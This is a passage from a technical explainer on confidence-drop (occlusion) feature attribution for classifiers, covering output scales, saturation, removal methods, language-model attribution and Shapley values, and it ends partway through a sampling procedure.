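# Explaining a classifier by how its predicted probability drops when features are removed

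## What a confidence-drop score is

A confidence-drop score measures how much one part of an input supports a classifier's prediction. To compute it, an analyst runs the classifier on the full input, removes one part (a word, a table column, a patch of an image), runs the classifier again and subtracts the second predicted probability from the first. If a spam filter gives an email a 0.93 probability of being spam, and 0.41 after the word "prize" is removed, "prize" scores 0.52.

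The technique belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining what models do. It is a form of local feature attribution, which gives each part of one input a score for one prediction. Researchers also call it occlusion, ablation or leave-one-out. It requires only query access to a model that returns probabilities. The main difficulty is interpreting the result, because a model can depend heavily on a part whose removal causes a tiny drop, and a large drop can come from how the analyst removed the part.

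### Probabilities, logits and log-odds

A classifier takes an input x and picks a label from a fixed list. A probabilistic classifier also gives each label a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. In this report, f(x) is the probability of one chosen label. Analysts usually choose the label with the highest probability, but any label will do. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) work with a model that gives a Titanic passenger a 67% chance of survival, and they note that one could also explain the 33% for "did not survive".

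Most neural classifiers reach their probabilities in two steps. The network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three does not change the probabilities. With two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function, p = 1/(1+exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits.

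The log-odds of a class are ln(p/(1−p)). They are 0 when p is one half, and they approach infinity as p approaches 1 and negative infinity as p approaches 0. With two classes, the log-odds equal z, so anyone who has the probability can compute z without access to the model's internals. With three or more classes, the log-odds of a class differ from its logit. In the example above, the top class has a logit of 2 and log-odds of 0.687.

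In "confidence drop", confidence means only the probability of the chosen class, but software does not always use the word that way. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven typed decision models, a recent kind of language model that returns probabilities over a declared set of answers and writes no text. Ollama, the program that served the models, also returned a field named "confidence", and Delaunay worked out that the program computed it from the probabilities by a fixed formula. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, one version of the formula gives 0.844 and an older one gives 0.632. The difference between two such readings is not a drop in probability. The newer formula also follows whichever class has the highest probability, so when removing features changes the prediction, the two readings belong to different classes.

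### The score, the procedure and the cost

For an input with M features, where a feature is any unit that the analyst scores as a whole, the score of feature i is

drop_i = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

A positive drop means the feature supported the class. A negative drop means the probability rose when the feature was removed, so the feature counted against the class.

Computing a prediction without a feature is difficult because most models cannot take an input with a missing value. A credit model with twelve columns, for example, needs twelve numbers. Removal therefore means any operation that stands for the feature's absence. For tables and images, this is usually putting a replacement value where the feature was. Text is a partial exception because a text model can take a shorter sentence as input, and Delaunay deletes the word and closes up the space.

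A second notation is useful when several features are removed at once. A coalition, S, is the set of features that remain, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call v the value function in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods. If N is the set of all features, the drop for feature i is v(N) minus v(N without i).

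In practice the work goes like this:

1. Divide the input into features.
2. Query the model with the full input. Note the class to explain and its probability.
3. Copy the input and remove feature i from the copy.
4. Query the model with the copy and read off the probability of the same class, even if another class is now on top.
5. Subtract, go back to the full input and repeat for the next feature.

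With a single replacement per feature, scoring an input takes M + 1 queries, one for the full input and one for each of its M features. Averaging over r replacements per feature takes 1 + rM. On one graphics card, Delaunay measured median times of 23 to 835 milliseconds per query for the seven decision models, so a 60-word text with one replacement per word would take between about 1.4 and 51 seconds. In the same tests, repeated calls with the same input returned identical numbers. Hosted text generators often don't do this, so it is worth checking on any new system. If the probability varies by 0.01 between identical calls, a drop of 0.01 is not evidence that the removed feature mattered.

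The method also requires choosing how to divide the input. Language models break text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. Delaunay gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which tokenizers split into several pieces. Removing one piece at a time to score it leaves the rest of the reading in place. Delaunay scores whole words instead, partly because people reason in words and partly because the seven models use three incompatible vocabularies.

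Researchers call the procedure "model-agnostic" because it doesn't require looking inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) that treating the model as a black box lets its builders use whatever kind of model works. The explanation also doesn't have to use the model's own representation of the input, so an analyst can score words even if a network turns them into long lists of numbers. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already argued that when a company replaces a model with a better one of a different type, its staff can keep reading the same kind of explanation.

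The effect of removing features can also be measured on outputs other than probabilities. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines input ablation as a distance d between a language model's output on a prompt and its output on the same prompt with some tokens missing. For example, the prompt might be a quiz question with and without the words "Hint: B". The confidence drop is the case in which d is the drop in one class's probability.

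### A small worked example

Take a model with two features, a and b, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The model computes

z = 1 + 3a + 3b and p = 1/(1+exp(−z)).

The input to explain has a = b = 1, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. There are only four coalitions, so we can write out the whole value function.

| Features kept | z (log-odds) | p |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 7 | 0.999 |
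| b only | 4 | 0.982 |
| a only | 4 | 0.982 |
| neither | 1 | 0.731 |

Features a and b each supply 3 of the 7 units of log-odds. Removing either one alone takes the probability from 0.999 to 0.982, so each gets a score of 0.017. Someone who saw only these two scores would probably decide that neither feature matters much. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.268, nearly eight times the sum of the two separate drops, because the probability is so close to 1 that it hardly changes until both features are removed.

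### Where the method came from

When Štrumbelj and Kononenko surveyed the field in 2010, they knew of two earlier methods that could explain a single prediction of any type of model, both from 2008. Both take the model's initial prediction and subtract its average prediction over altered values of the feature. This is the score defined above, except that it averages over many replacements instead of using one. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method applies to any classifier that returns probabilities and offers three scales for expressing the difference. The other method comes from Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine's *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*.

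In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. They wanted to know whether their network recognised the object or just its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car with writing on it, the strongest pattern detector in the network's fifth layer responded to the writing, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In that picture, at least, strong activation inside the network was a poor guide to what its answer depended on. Zeiler and Fergus showed results for three photographs, which is enough to illustrate the technique but too few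 to establish how the network treats images in general.

### What it means for a model to rely on a feature

People compute these scores to find out what a model relies on. A model relies on a feature at a given input if changing that feature, alone or together with others, changes the output. The definition includes "together with others" because of cases like (1 OR 1), an example that Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe. The answer is 1, and hiding either value alone leaves it at 1, so both drops are zero. With both hidden, the answer is 1 in only three of the four possible cases. The answer therefore relies on each value, but removing one value at a time can't reveal this.

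A drop above zero proves that the classifier relies on the feature at that input, provided that the removal changed nothing else. A drop of zero is, by itself, only weak evidence that the classifier ignores the feature.

Even a sound finding about which features a model relies on applies only to that model. Readers easily mistake it for a claim about what predicts the label in the data or what causes the outcome in the world, and the three can differ completely.

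*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between what a model uses and what the data imply. Using health records of 25,535 people, the researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index, so changing it cannot change the model's output, and its confidence drop is zero. But body mass index is correlated with waist circumference, so knowing it helps predict the model's output. When Chen and colleagues filled in missing features with what the known ones implied, body mass index received some of the credit for the model's predictions. They do not regard this as a mistake. Such credit can be a useful warning that a model is using permitted columns as a stand-in for a forbidden one, such as a protected characteristic.

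They argue that the right choice depends on the use, and two experiments support this. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan default on LendingClub data and ranked each applicant's features in two ways, by what the model uses and by what is informative in the data. They then set the top features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further under the ranking by what the model uses, which is the ranking a rejected applicant would want. The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The ranking by what is informative in the data recovered more of the 40, because the trained model had kept some genes and ignored others that carried much the same information.

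The gene experiment comes close to a causal finding only because Chen and colleagues constructed the response themselves and so knew which genes caused it. A gene that merely rises and falls with a causal one would also get credit, and telling the two apart would take a laboratory experiment. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations, and that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data were generated, which authors rarely state. For example, a hospital model might predict a high risk of death for patients whose records show a visit from the chaplain. Deleting that entry lowers the prediction, so the model does rely on it, but cancelling the visit would not save any patients. Similarly, changing an applicant's entries in the loan experiment lowers the predicted risk, but this does not establish whether the applicant would then repay.

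### Three choices that fix a score

Two analysts can compute confidence-drop scores for the same prediction of the same model and get different results. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 published methods and showed that three choices define each of them: how to remove features, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the results into a score for each feature. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others.

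| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (the grey square) | set to zero | prediction | remove each feature alone |
| PredDiff | average over likely values given the other features | prediction | remove each feature alone |
| LIME for images | set to a default value | prediction | fit a simple additive model |
| KernelSHAP | average over values from the data at large | prediction | Shapley value |
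| Permutation test | average over values from the data at large | error over a whole dataset | remove each feature alone |

The Shapley value in the table is the average amount a feature adds to v over all orders in which features can be included. Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in how they fill in the removed features. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 further methods just by recombining the options.

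Of the three choices, people most often leave the removal method unstated, though it can change the score a lot. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska, then altered the seals and recorded how far the detector's confidence fell. With the same detector and the same 76 test images, the average fall was 0.97 when they masked the seal, 0.87 when they replaced it with noise and 0.27 when they blurred it. They conclude that the detector relies on intact body contours, which a blur partly preserves. They also concede that such edits produce unusual images, so some of the fall may be a reaction to the edit.

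*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter companion to *Explaining by Removing* by the same three authors, gives a definition that helps with such cases. It extends the model to partial inputs through a "subset function", whose output must depend only on the features that remain, not on the original values of the missing ones. Setting a feature to zero meets this condition because the result is the same whatever the original value was. Strictly speaking, a blur fails it because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, so a pale seal leaves a different smudge from a dark one. The 0.27 is therefore better read as the effect of losing fine detail than of losing the seal.

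Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a ranking should publish the assumptions with it. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Since the choices are independent, an analyst can make them in any order, but some orders waste less effort. The analyst can choose the output number first, because the same queries yield both probabilities and log-odds, so changing it later requires no new queries. The next choice is whether to remove features singly or in groups, which determines which coalitions to query and how many queries to run. Choosing what replaces the removed features is hardest and can wait until last, when the analyst should know whether the scores are meant to describe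 the model or the data.

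## Choosing which output number to track

The same two queries can give very different scores, depending on whether the analyst subtracts probabilities, their logarithms or the log-odds. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered all three options in 2008. Let p be the probability of the chosen class on the full input, and q its probability after the removal of a feature. The three scores are:

- difference of probabilities: p − q
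- difference of log probabilities: log₂ p − log₂ q
- weight of evidence: log₂(p/(1−p)) − log₂(q/(1−q))

The first score is the drop in confidence. The third is the drop in base-2 log-odds. Both logarithmic scores are in bits, and multiplying by 0.693 converts them to natural units.

Their Boolean example has four features, each 0 or 1, and a class C defined as A1 and (A2 = A3), so A4 is irrelevant. At the input (1,0,0,1) the class is true, and a perfect model gives it a probability of 1. Removing A1 means averaging the model's output over both values of A1. With the other features unchanged, C is true when A1 is 1 and false when it is 0, so the average, q, is 0.5 and the difference of probabilities is also 0.5.

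Weight of evidence doesn't give finite scores here because the log-odds of a probability of 1 are infinite. The usual fix is the Laplace correction, which *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) also uses. It replaces p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes, as if the training data held one extra example of each class. With two classes and one training example for each of the 16 possible inputs, p becomes 17/18 and q stays at 9/18. A1, A2 and A3 then each have a difference of log probabilities of log₂(17/9), or 0.92 bits, and a weight of evidence of log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. A4 gets zero on both measures.

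The weight of evidence of 4.09 bits depends heavily on the correction. With 1,000 training examples, the same model and input would give 9.97 bits, while the difference of log probabilities would rise only from 0.92 to just under 1. Once a model's probability reaches 1, the size of a weight of evidence mostly reflects the method the analyst used to keep it finite.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko still made weight of evidence their default, and there is a good case for it. With two classes, it gives the opposite class the same score with the sign reversed. The difference of probabilities does too, but it is not very sensitive to changes near 0 or 1. The difference of log probabilities is sensitive to changes near 0 but not near 1. If a feature moves one class from 0.98 to 0.99, it moves the other from 0.02 to 0.01. The log-probability scores for this single change are 0.015 bits and −1 bit,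 while weight of evidence gives 1.01 bits and −1.01 bits.

Lenders have long used weight of evidence to build credit scorecards. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, apply it to individual applicants. Suppose the default rate is 10% among applicants who match the rest of a person's record, and 20% among those who also match that person's card balances and limits. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight of evidence from the balances and limits is ln 2.25, or 0.81 natural units.

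### Saturation

In the model z = 1 + 3a + 3b, removing feature a lowered the probability by only 0.017. With a constant of −2 instead of 1, the same removal lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.731, a drop of 0.251. Feature a adds 3 to the log-odds in both models, but the drop is about fifteen times larger in the second because the prediction starts lower on the logistic curve, where the curve is steeper.

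The table shows the three scores, in natural units, for these two removals, for the credit example and for a class that was very unlikely before the removal.

| Probability before and after removal | Drop in probability | Drop in log probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.982 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 3.00 |
| 0.982 to 0.731 | 0.251 | 0.295 | 3.00 |
| 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0.81 |
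| 0.0010 to 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Saturation matters in practice because many classifiers output top probabilities close to 1. Delaunay notes that the top probability of the seven decision models often exceeds 0.95. A fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, for example, lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

Researchers who study networks' internals have run into the same problem. In activation patching, they overwrite some of a network's internal values with values from a run on a different input, then measure how the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend computing several output measures, since each takes almost no extra computation once the model has run.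 They trust the difference between two logits most when the measures disagree.

Probability and logit difference can give very different results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their ratio for the importance of the last token of a fact's subject was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt in another way, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

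Log-odds correct for the shape of the logistic curve, but they cannot reveal a feature whose loss another feature fully makes up for. In (1 OR 1), hiding one value leaves the output unchanged on every scale. Real cases often involve both problems. For example, a model gave a stroke patient in one of Delaunay's case notes a 0.987 probability of needing immediate care, and removing any single word lowered that probability by at most 0.008. That is at most about 0.5 in log-odds, so saturation explains only part of the small score. The note also describes the stroke in several ways, so the remaining words still support the prediction.

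### Clipping, rounding and averaging

An analyst who works in log-odds has to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The Laplace correction does this, but it requires knowing the size of the training set, which outsiders often don't. Clipping is simpler. The analyst picks a small number ε, raises any probability below ε to ε, and lowers any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. Delaunay uses ε = 0.0001, which keeps log-odds between −9.21 and 9.21. He got the same word rankings with every ε he tried from 0.00001 to 0.001, but the size of a score still depends on ε when a probability used to compute it has been clipped.

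Rounding causes a related problem. A service that reports 0.999 to three decimals could have computed anything from 0.9985 to 0.9995, and the log-odds of those two numbers are 6.5 and 7.6. A difference of 1 in log-odds between two features could therefore be due to rounding alone, so unrounded probabilities are worth requesting before converting to log-odds.

When the analyst averages over several replacements for a feature, the score also depends on whether they average the log-odds directly or average the probabilities and then convert to log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give a case in which the log-odds are 0 for half of the replacements and 4 for the other half. The average log-odds are 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, which average to 0.741, and this converts to log-odds of 1.05. If the full input had log-odds of 4, the feature would score 2 if the analyst averaged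 log-odds and 2.95 if they averaged probabilities first.

Averaging probabilities before converting to log-odds fits the idea of a prediction made without knowing the feature. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that this gives the true log-odds given the remaining features, as long as the model's probabilities are correct and the replacement values follow the removed feature's distribution given the remaining ones. Zintgraf and colleagues also average probabilities first. Averaging log-odds gives the typical change in log-odds per replacement, which is also a reasonable goal, but a few replacements with extreme probabilities can dominate the average.

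### When probability is the right scale

Probability is the natural scale when people act on the probability itself. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%, and an applicant is at 30%. Any removal that lowers the risk by at least 7 points reverses the refusal, and the analyst can read this straight from the confidence drops. (The cutoff can also be converted to log-odds, where it is −1.21, but few loan officers would thank anyone for that.)

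The same goes for expected costs and profits, which are proportional to probability. If a customer would spend $200, a drop of 0.05 in the probability of purchase costs the shop an expected $10, whether the drop is from 0.95 to 0.90 or from 0.50 to 0.45. In log-odds, the first drop is almost four times as large as the second. Log-odds can also make trivial changes look important, as in the last row of the table, where a very unlikely class becomes even less likely.

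A large drop doesn't always change the decision, though. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) construct a system that acts when the score A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 is at least 1. With all three features equal to 1, the score is 22. Setting A3 to 0 lowers it to 2, while setting either A1 or A2 to 0 lowers it to 11. A3 is therefore the most important feature by size of drop, but it never affects the decision, because the score is at least 1 whenever A1 or A2 is present and 0 when both are absent, regardless of A3.

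They also looked at real loan applications from LendingClub, with a simulated lender that used the 23% cutoff. For one refused loan of $28,000, replacing the loan amount with the average was enough to reverse the refusal. Replacing the applicant's annual income and length of credit history together also reversed it, but replacing either one alone did not.

An analyst who cares only about the decision could record 1 if it stays the same after a removal and 0 if it changes, but this discards a lot of information. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing measures can make real contributors look unimportant because none of them crosses the threshold alone, or give all the credit to the one that happens to cross it. A sensible compromise is to report confidence drops and mark the removals that changed the decision.

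### Drops caused by a rival class

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so a class's probability can fall when another class's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.665. If removing a feature raises the second logit to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the first class's probability falls to 0.259.

Switching to log-odds does not help. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, a 2020 paper on human and machine vision, derives the formula for class c:

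log-odds of c = z_c − ln(sum of exp(z_i) over all the other classes)

The rivals' logits are in the second term. In the example, the log-odds of the first class fall from 0.69 to −1.05.

Zintgraf and colleagues saw this effect in an image classifier whose three most likely labels for a photograph were all kinds of elephant. When they tracked the logits, the maps of important regions looked much alike for all three labels, since the same body parts identify any elephant. When they tracked the probabilities, the maps differed, and the ears stood out as what separated the top label from the other two. The logit maps are useful for seeing what makes the animal look like a particular kind of elephant, and the probability maps for seeing why the classifier picked that kind over the others.

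The probabilities of the other classes often show where a drop came from. The log ratio of two probabilities, ln(p₁/p₂), equals z₁ − z₂, so it depends only on those two classes. In the example, ln(p₁/p₂) falls from 1 to −1 while ln(p₁/p₃) stays at 2, so the second class became more probable relative to both the first and the third.

These ratios suit questions about two particular answers. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that the difference between two logits can increase because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, and that merely damaging the model can lower the wrong answer's logit. Delaunay prefers to compare the predicted class with all the others together, partly because choosing any single reference class would be arbitrary.

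### Why raw logits can mislead

Someone with access to the logits might want to avoid rivals altogether by tracking z_c alone. The difficulty is that a logit has no fixed zero. If t is added to every logit, softmax becomes

exp(z_c + t) / Σ exp(z_i + t) = exp(t)·exp(z_c) / (exp(t)·Σ exp(z_i)) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i)

and every probability stays the same. The shift t can even vary from one input to the next, as long as it is equal for all classes. Suppose a network adds 5 to all three logits whenever the top left corner of a picture is visible. Its logits on a full picture are then 7, 6 and 5, where an ordinary network has 2, 1 and 0. Covering the corner lowers the first logit by 5 and changes no probability at all.

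Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a network. They took the image classifier VGG19 and added to all of its logits a quantity computed from the top left corner of its last pooling layer. This left the output probabilities unchanged, but a gradient-based method that used the logits now highlighted the upper left of the image, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. When the method used probabilities instead, its maps were the same as before. Lerma and Lucas add that the problem extends to methods based on finite differences, which would include measuring how much a logit drops when a feature is removed.

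This can happen in ordinary training, without anyone tampering with the network. Training adjusts a classifier according to its probabilities, so it doesn't correct a shift in the logits that leaves those probabilities unchanged. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas observe that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different logits.

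This also changes how to read the elephant maps and the three-class example. Raising the second logit by 2 changes the probabilities in the same way as lowering the first and third logits by 2. Because the model's predictions can't distinguish these two cases, the claim that a class lost no support of its own is about the network's internal values rather than its predictions.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, gives a reason to track raw logits. They can reveal parts of a model that push an answer down even when its probability is already near 0 and can't show the effect. The study also gives reasons to look at probabilities as well, since they show how an answer compares with every other possible token and allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. Anyone who uses logits should at least subtract the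 average logit from each one, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest. This removes any shift common to all classes: 7, 6, 5 and 2, 1, 0 both become 1, 0, −1.

### Which class to follow

Tracking the highest probability, instead of the probability of one fixed class, can hide a change in the predicted class. If removing a word changes the probabilities of "spam" and "not spam" from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the highest probability is still 0.6, even though the probability of "spam" has fallen by 0.2.

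With two classes, the drop for one is the negative of the drop for the other, so one set of scores is enough. With more classes, the drops still add up to zero, but one class's drop doesn't determine the others. In the three-class example, they are 0.406, −0.461 and 0.055. Scoring the runner-up as well helps explain negative scores. Zintgraf and colleagues found that parts of a cockatoo's body counted against the label "cockatoo", most likely because they raised the probability of the runner-up, "white wolf".

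Some questions cover several labels, such as why a classifier predicted an elephant of any kind. The analyst should then add up the probabilities of all the elephant labels, once for the full input and once after the removal, before subtracting the totals or converting them to log-odds. Shifts in probability between elephant labels cancel out in these totals, but they would not if the analyst added up a separate log-odds score for each label.

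### Language models

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so an analyst who uses one as a classifier must decide which tokens stand for the answer. The simplest way is to ask for a one-letter label and track that letter's probability. However, this probability also depends on how likely the model is to produce tokens that aren't labels. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.60, "B" has 0.20 and everything else has 0.20, and deleting the sentence "Reply with one letter" changes these to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The probability of "A" has halved, but "A" is still three times as likely as "B". Dividing each label's probability by the total for all labels gives "A" 0.75 before and after the deletion, so the measured drop is zero.

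Delaunay handled two ordinary language models in this way, applying softmax to the log probabilities of the option letters alone. The server returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for about 10% of the queries to one model, this list omitted at least one letter. He gave the missing letters a log probability of −30. This is a form of clipping, and any log-odds score that uses the −30 depends partly on the analyst's choice of that value.

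For longer responses, the analyst can compute how likely the model is to write the original response from the altered input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this to find which sentences of a source text led to a response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly with length. A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.0052. If removing a feature lowers each token's probability to 0.85, the response's probability falls to 0.0003. That is a drop of only 0.0049, while the log probability falls by 2.86.

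Analysts therefore score responses with logarithms. The leave-one-out score in *ContextCite* is the drop in log probability, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the response's probability by a factor of at least 2, or 0.69 in log probability. Their method fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response, because a linear model can predict any number but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses log-odds. For a long response, log probability and log-odds hardly differ, because the response's probability p is so small that 1 − p is almost 1.

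Cohen-Wang and colleagues also score single statements within a response, by computing the probability of the statement's tokens given the altered input and the response up to that point. This limits the score to one statement, but the model can now use the earlier part of the response in place of the removed text. If the first sentence of an answer names a city and the third repeats the name, the model can copy it from the first, so the source sentence may get a low score for the repetition.

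Tracking the probability of a fixed response also ties the score to exact wording. The probability can fall because a paraphrase has become more likely, or stay high because the model can produce the answer without the removed text. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) describe a passage about an old version of the programming library pandas that supports the model's answer but can get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. They prefer to check whether the answer is still correct after a removal. This is closer to what users care about, but it requires a known correct answer and is as coarse as any other yes-or-no measure.

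### Fields named "confidence"

Before subtracting anything, it is worth checking what the software actually returns. Ollama's documentation describes its "confidence" field loosely as showing how concentrated the probabilities are. Delaunay found no separate estimate of uncertainty behind it, only a formula that changed between versions. For K classes, the two formulas are:

- version 0.40.13: 1 + (Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln K
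- version 0.40.16: (highest p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

They account for the two readings in the earlier example, where a top probability of 0.896 gave 0.632 and 0.844. Neither reading is the probability that the model is right.

The newer formula magnifies drops in the top probability. A fall of 0.10 becomes a fall of 0.15 in "confidence" with three classes and 0.20 with two. The features keep the same ranking as long as the top class stays the same. The older formula can also change the ranking, because it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, it gives 0.39 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but 0.14 for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so removing a feature could lower the score by 0.25 without changing the top probability.

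Merging classes causes another problem for the newer field. In one of Delaunay's tests, two of the three classes together meant "does not follow". If those two classes have probabilities of 0.30 each and the third has 0.40, "does not follow" has a probability of 0.60, but the newer field is 0.10 because Ollama computes it from the 0.40 before the classes are merged. For all seven models on that test, the field was worse than the merged probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

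A log with only the newer field is enough to calculate the top probability, which is c(1 − 1/K) + 1/K, where c is the recorded confidence and K is the number of classes. The older field alone generally isn't enough when there are three or more classes, because many different sets of probabilities give the same value.

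## Removing features one at a time or in groups

In Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's Boolean example, the class is true exactly when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. At the input (0,0,1,0) the class is false, and removing any single feature leaves it false, because A2 and A3 still differ without A1, and A1 is still 0 without A2 or A3. Every feature therefore scores zero, although only A4 is irrelevant. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko admit this weakness, which arises because their method changes one value at a time, while the class here changes only if two values change together.

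The obvious remedy is to remove features in groups, but there are usually too many groups to test them all. A 60-word text has 1,770 pairs of words, 34,220 triples and more than 10¹⁸ groups of all sizes. Practical methods test only a small share of the groups and combine the results into one score per feature.

### Redundancy and conjunction

Two hypothetical models each use two features, a and b, both present in the input. One model's rule is "a or b", and the other's is "a and b". Each model gives the class a probability of 0.98 when its rule holds and 0.02 otherwise.

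| Features kept | Rule "a or b" | Rule "a and b" |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| a only | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| b only | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Removing either feature alone doesn't change the probability under "a or b", but lowers it by 0.96 under "a and b". Removing both features lowers it by 0.96 in either model, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in the first model, which is far too little, and to 1.92 in the second, which is twice the actual drop. The scores under "a or b" are still 0 when the drops are measured in log-odds.

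A leave-one-out score measures whether a feature is necessary, given everything else in the input. Adding a single feature to an empty input measures whether that feature is sufficient. This second score would be 0.96 for each feature under "a or b" and 0 under "a and b", so it fails on the rule where leave-one-out works well.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages over these two cases and everything between them. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are features and the winnings are the model's output. Imagine adding the features to an empty input in random order and noting how much each one raises v when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

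φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features there are two orders. The first feature to arrive contributes 0.96 under "a or b", and the second contributes 0.96 under "a and b". The other feature contributes nothing in each case, so a and b each average 0.48 under both rules.

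The leave-one-out score is the term of this sum in which S contains all the other features. Its weight in the average is 1/M, or one tenth for an input with ten features.

In the running example, where the log-odds are 1 + 3a + 3b, adding a to an empty input raises the probability by 0.251, and adding it when b is already there raises it by 0.017. The average, 0.134, is a's contribution. Feature b contributes the same amount, and together they account for the 0.268 drop in probability when both are removed. In the 2008 example, the probability of "false" is 0.75 when nothing is known and reaches 1 once either A1 or both A2 and A3 are known. A1 contributes 0.167, A2 and A3 contribute 0.042 each, and A4 contributes zero.

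Štrumbelj and Kononenko reached the same formula from a different starting point. They assumed that every set of features might make a contribution of its own, which they called an interaction, and that the features in the set should share it equally. In (1 OR 1), knowing either value raises the probability that the answer is 1 by 1/4, from 3/4 to 1. Knowing both also raises it by 1/4, which is 1/4 less than the sum of the two separate contributions, so the pair has an interaction of −1/4. Each value takes half of this interaction, so its total contribution is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. They proved that this way of sharing always gives the Shapley value.

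Four conditions, usually called axioms, single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the output for the full input and for the empty one.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

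Leave-one-out scores satisfy the last three and fail efficiency, as the totals of 0 and 1.92 above illustrate.

### Sampling and its error

An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^M coalitions of M features. That is 1,024 queries for 10 features and about a million for 20, which would take nearly seven hours at 23 milliseconds per query. If removal means averaging over many replacements, each coalition needs several queries.

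Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid this by sampling. To score feature i of an input x, they repeat the following steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features, and a random instance y.
2. Copy y, and give feature i and all the features before it in the order their values from x. Query the model.
3. Change feature i back to its value in y and query again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

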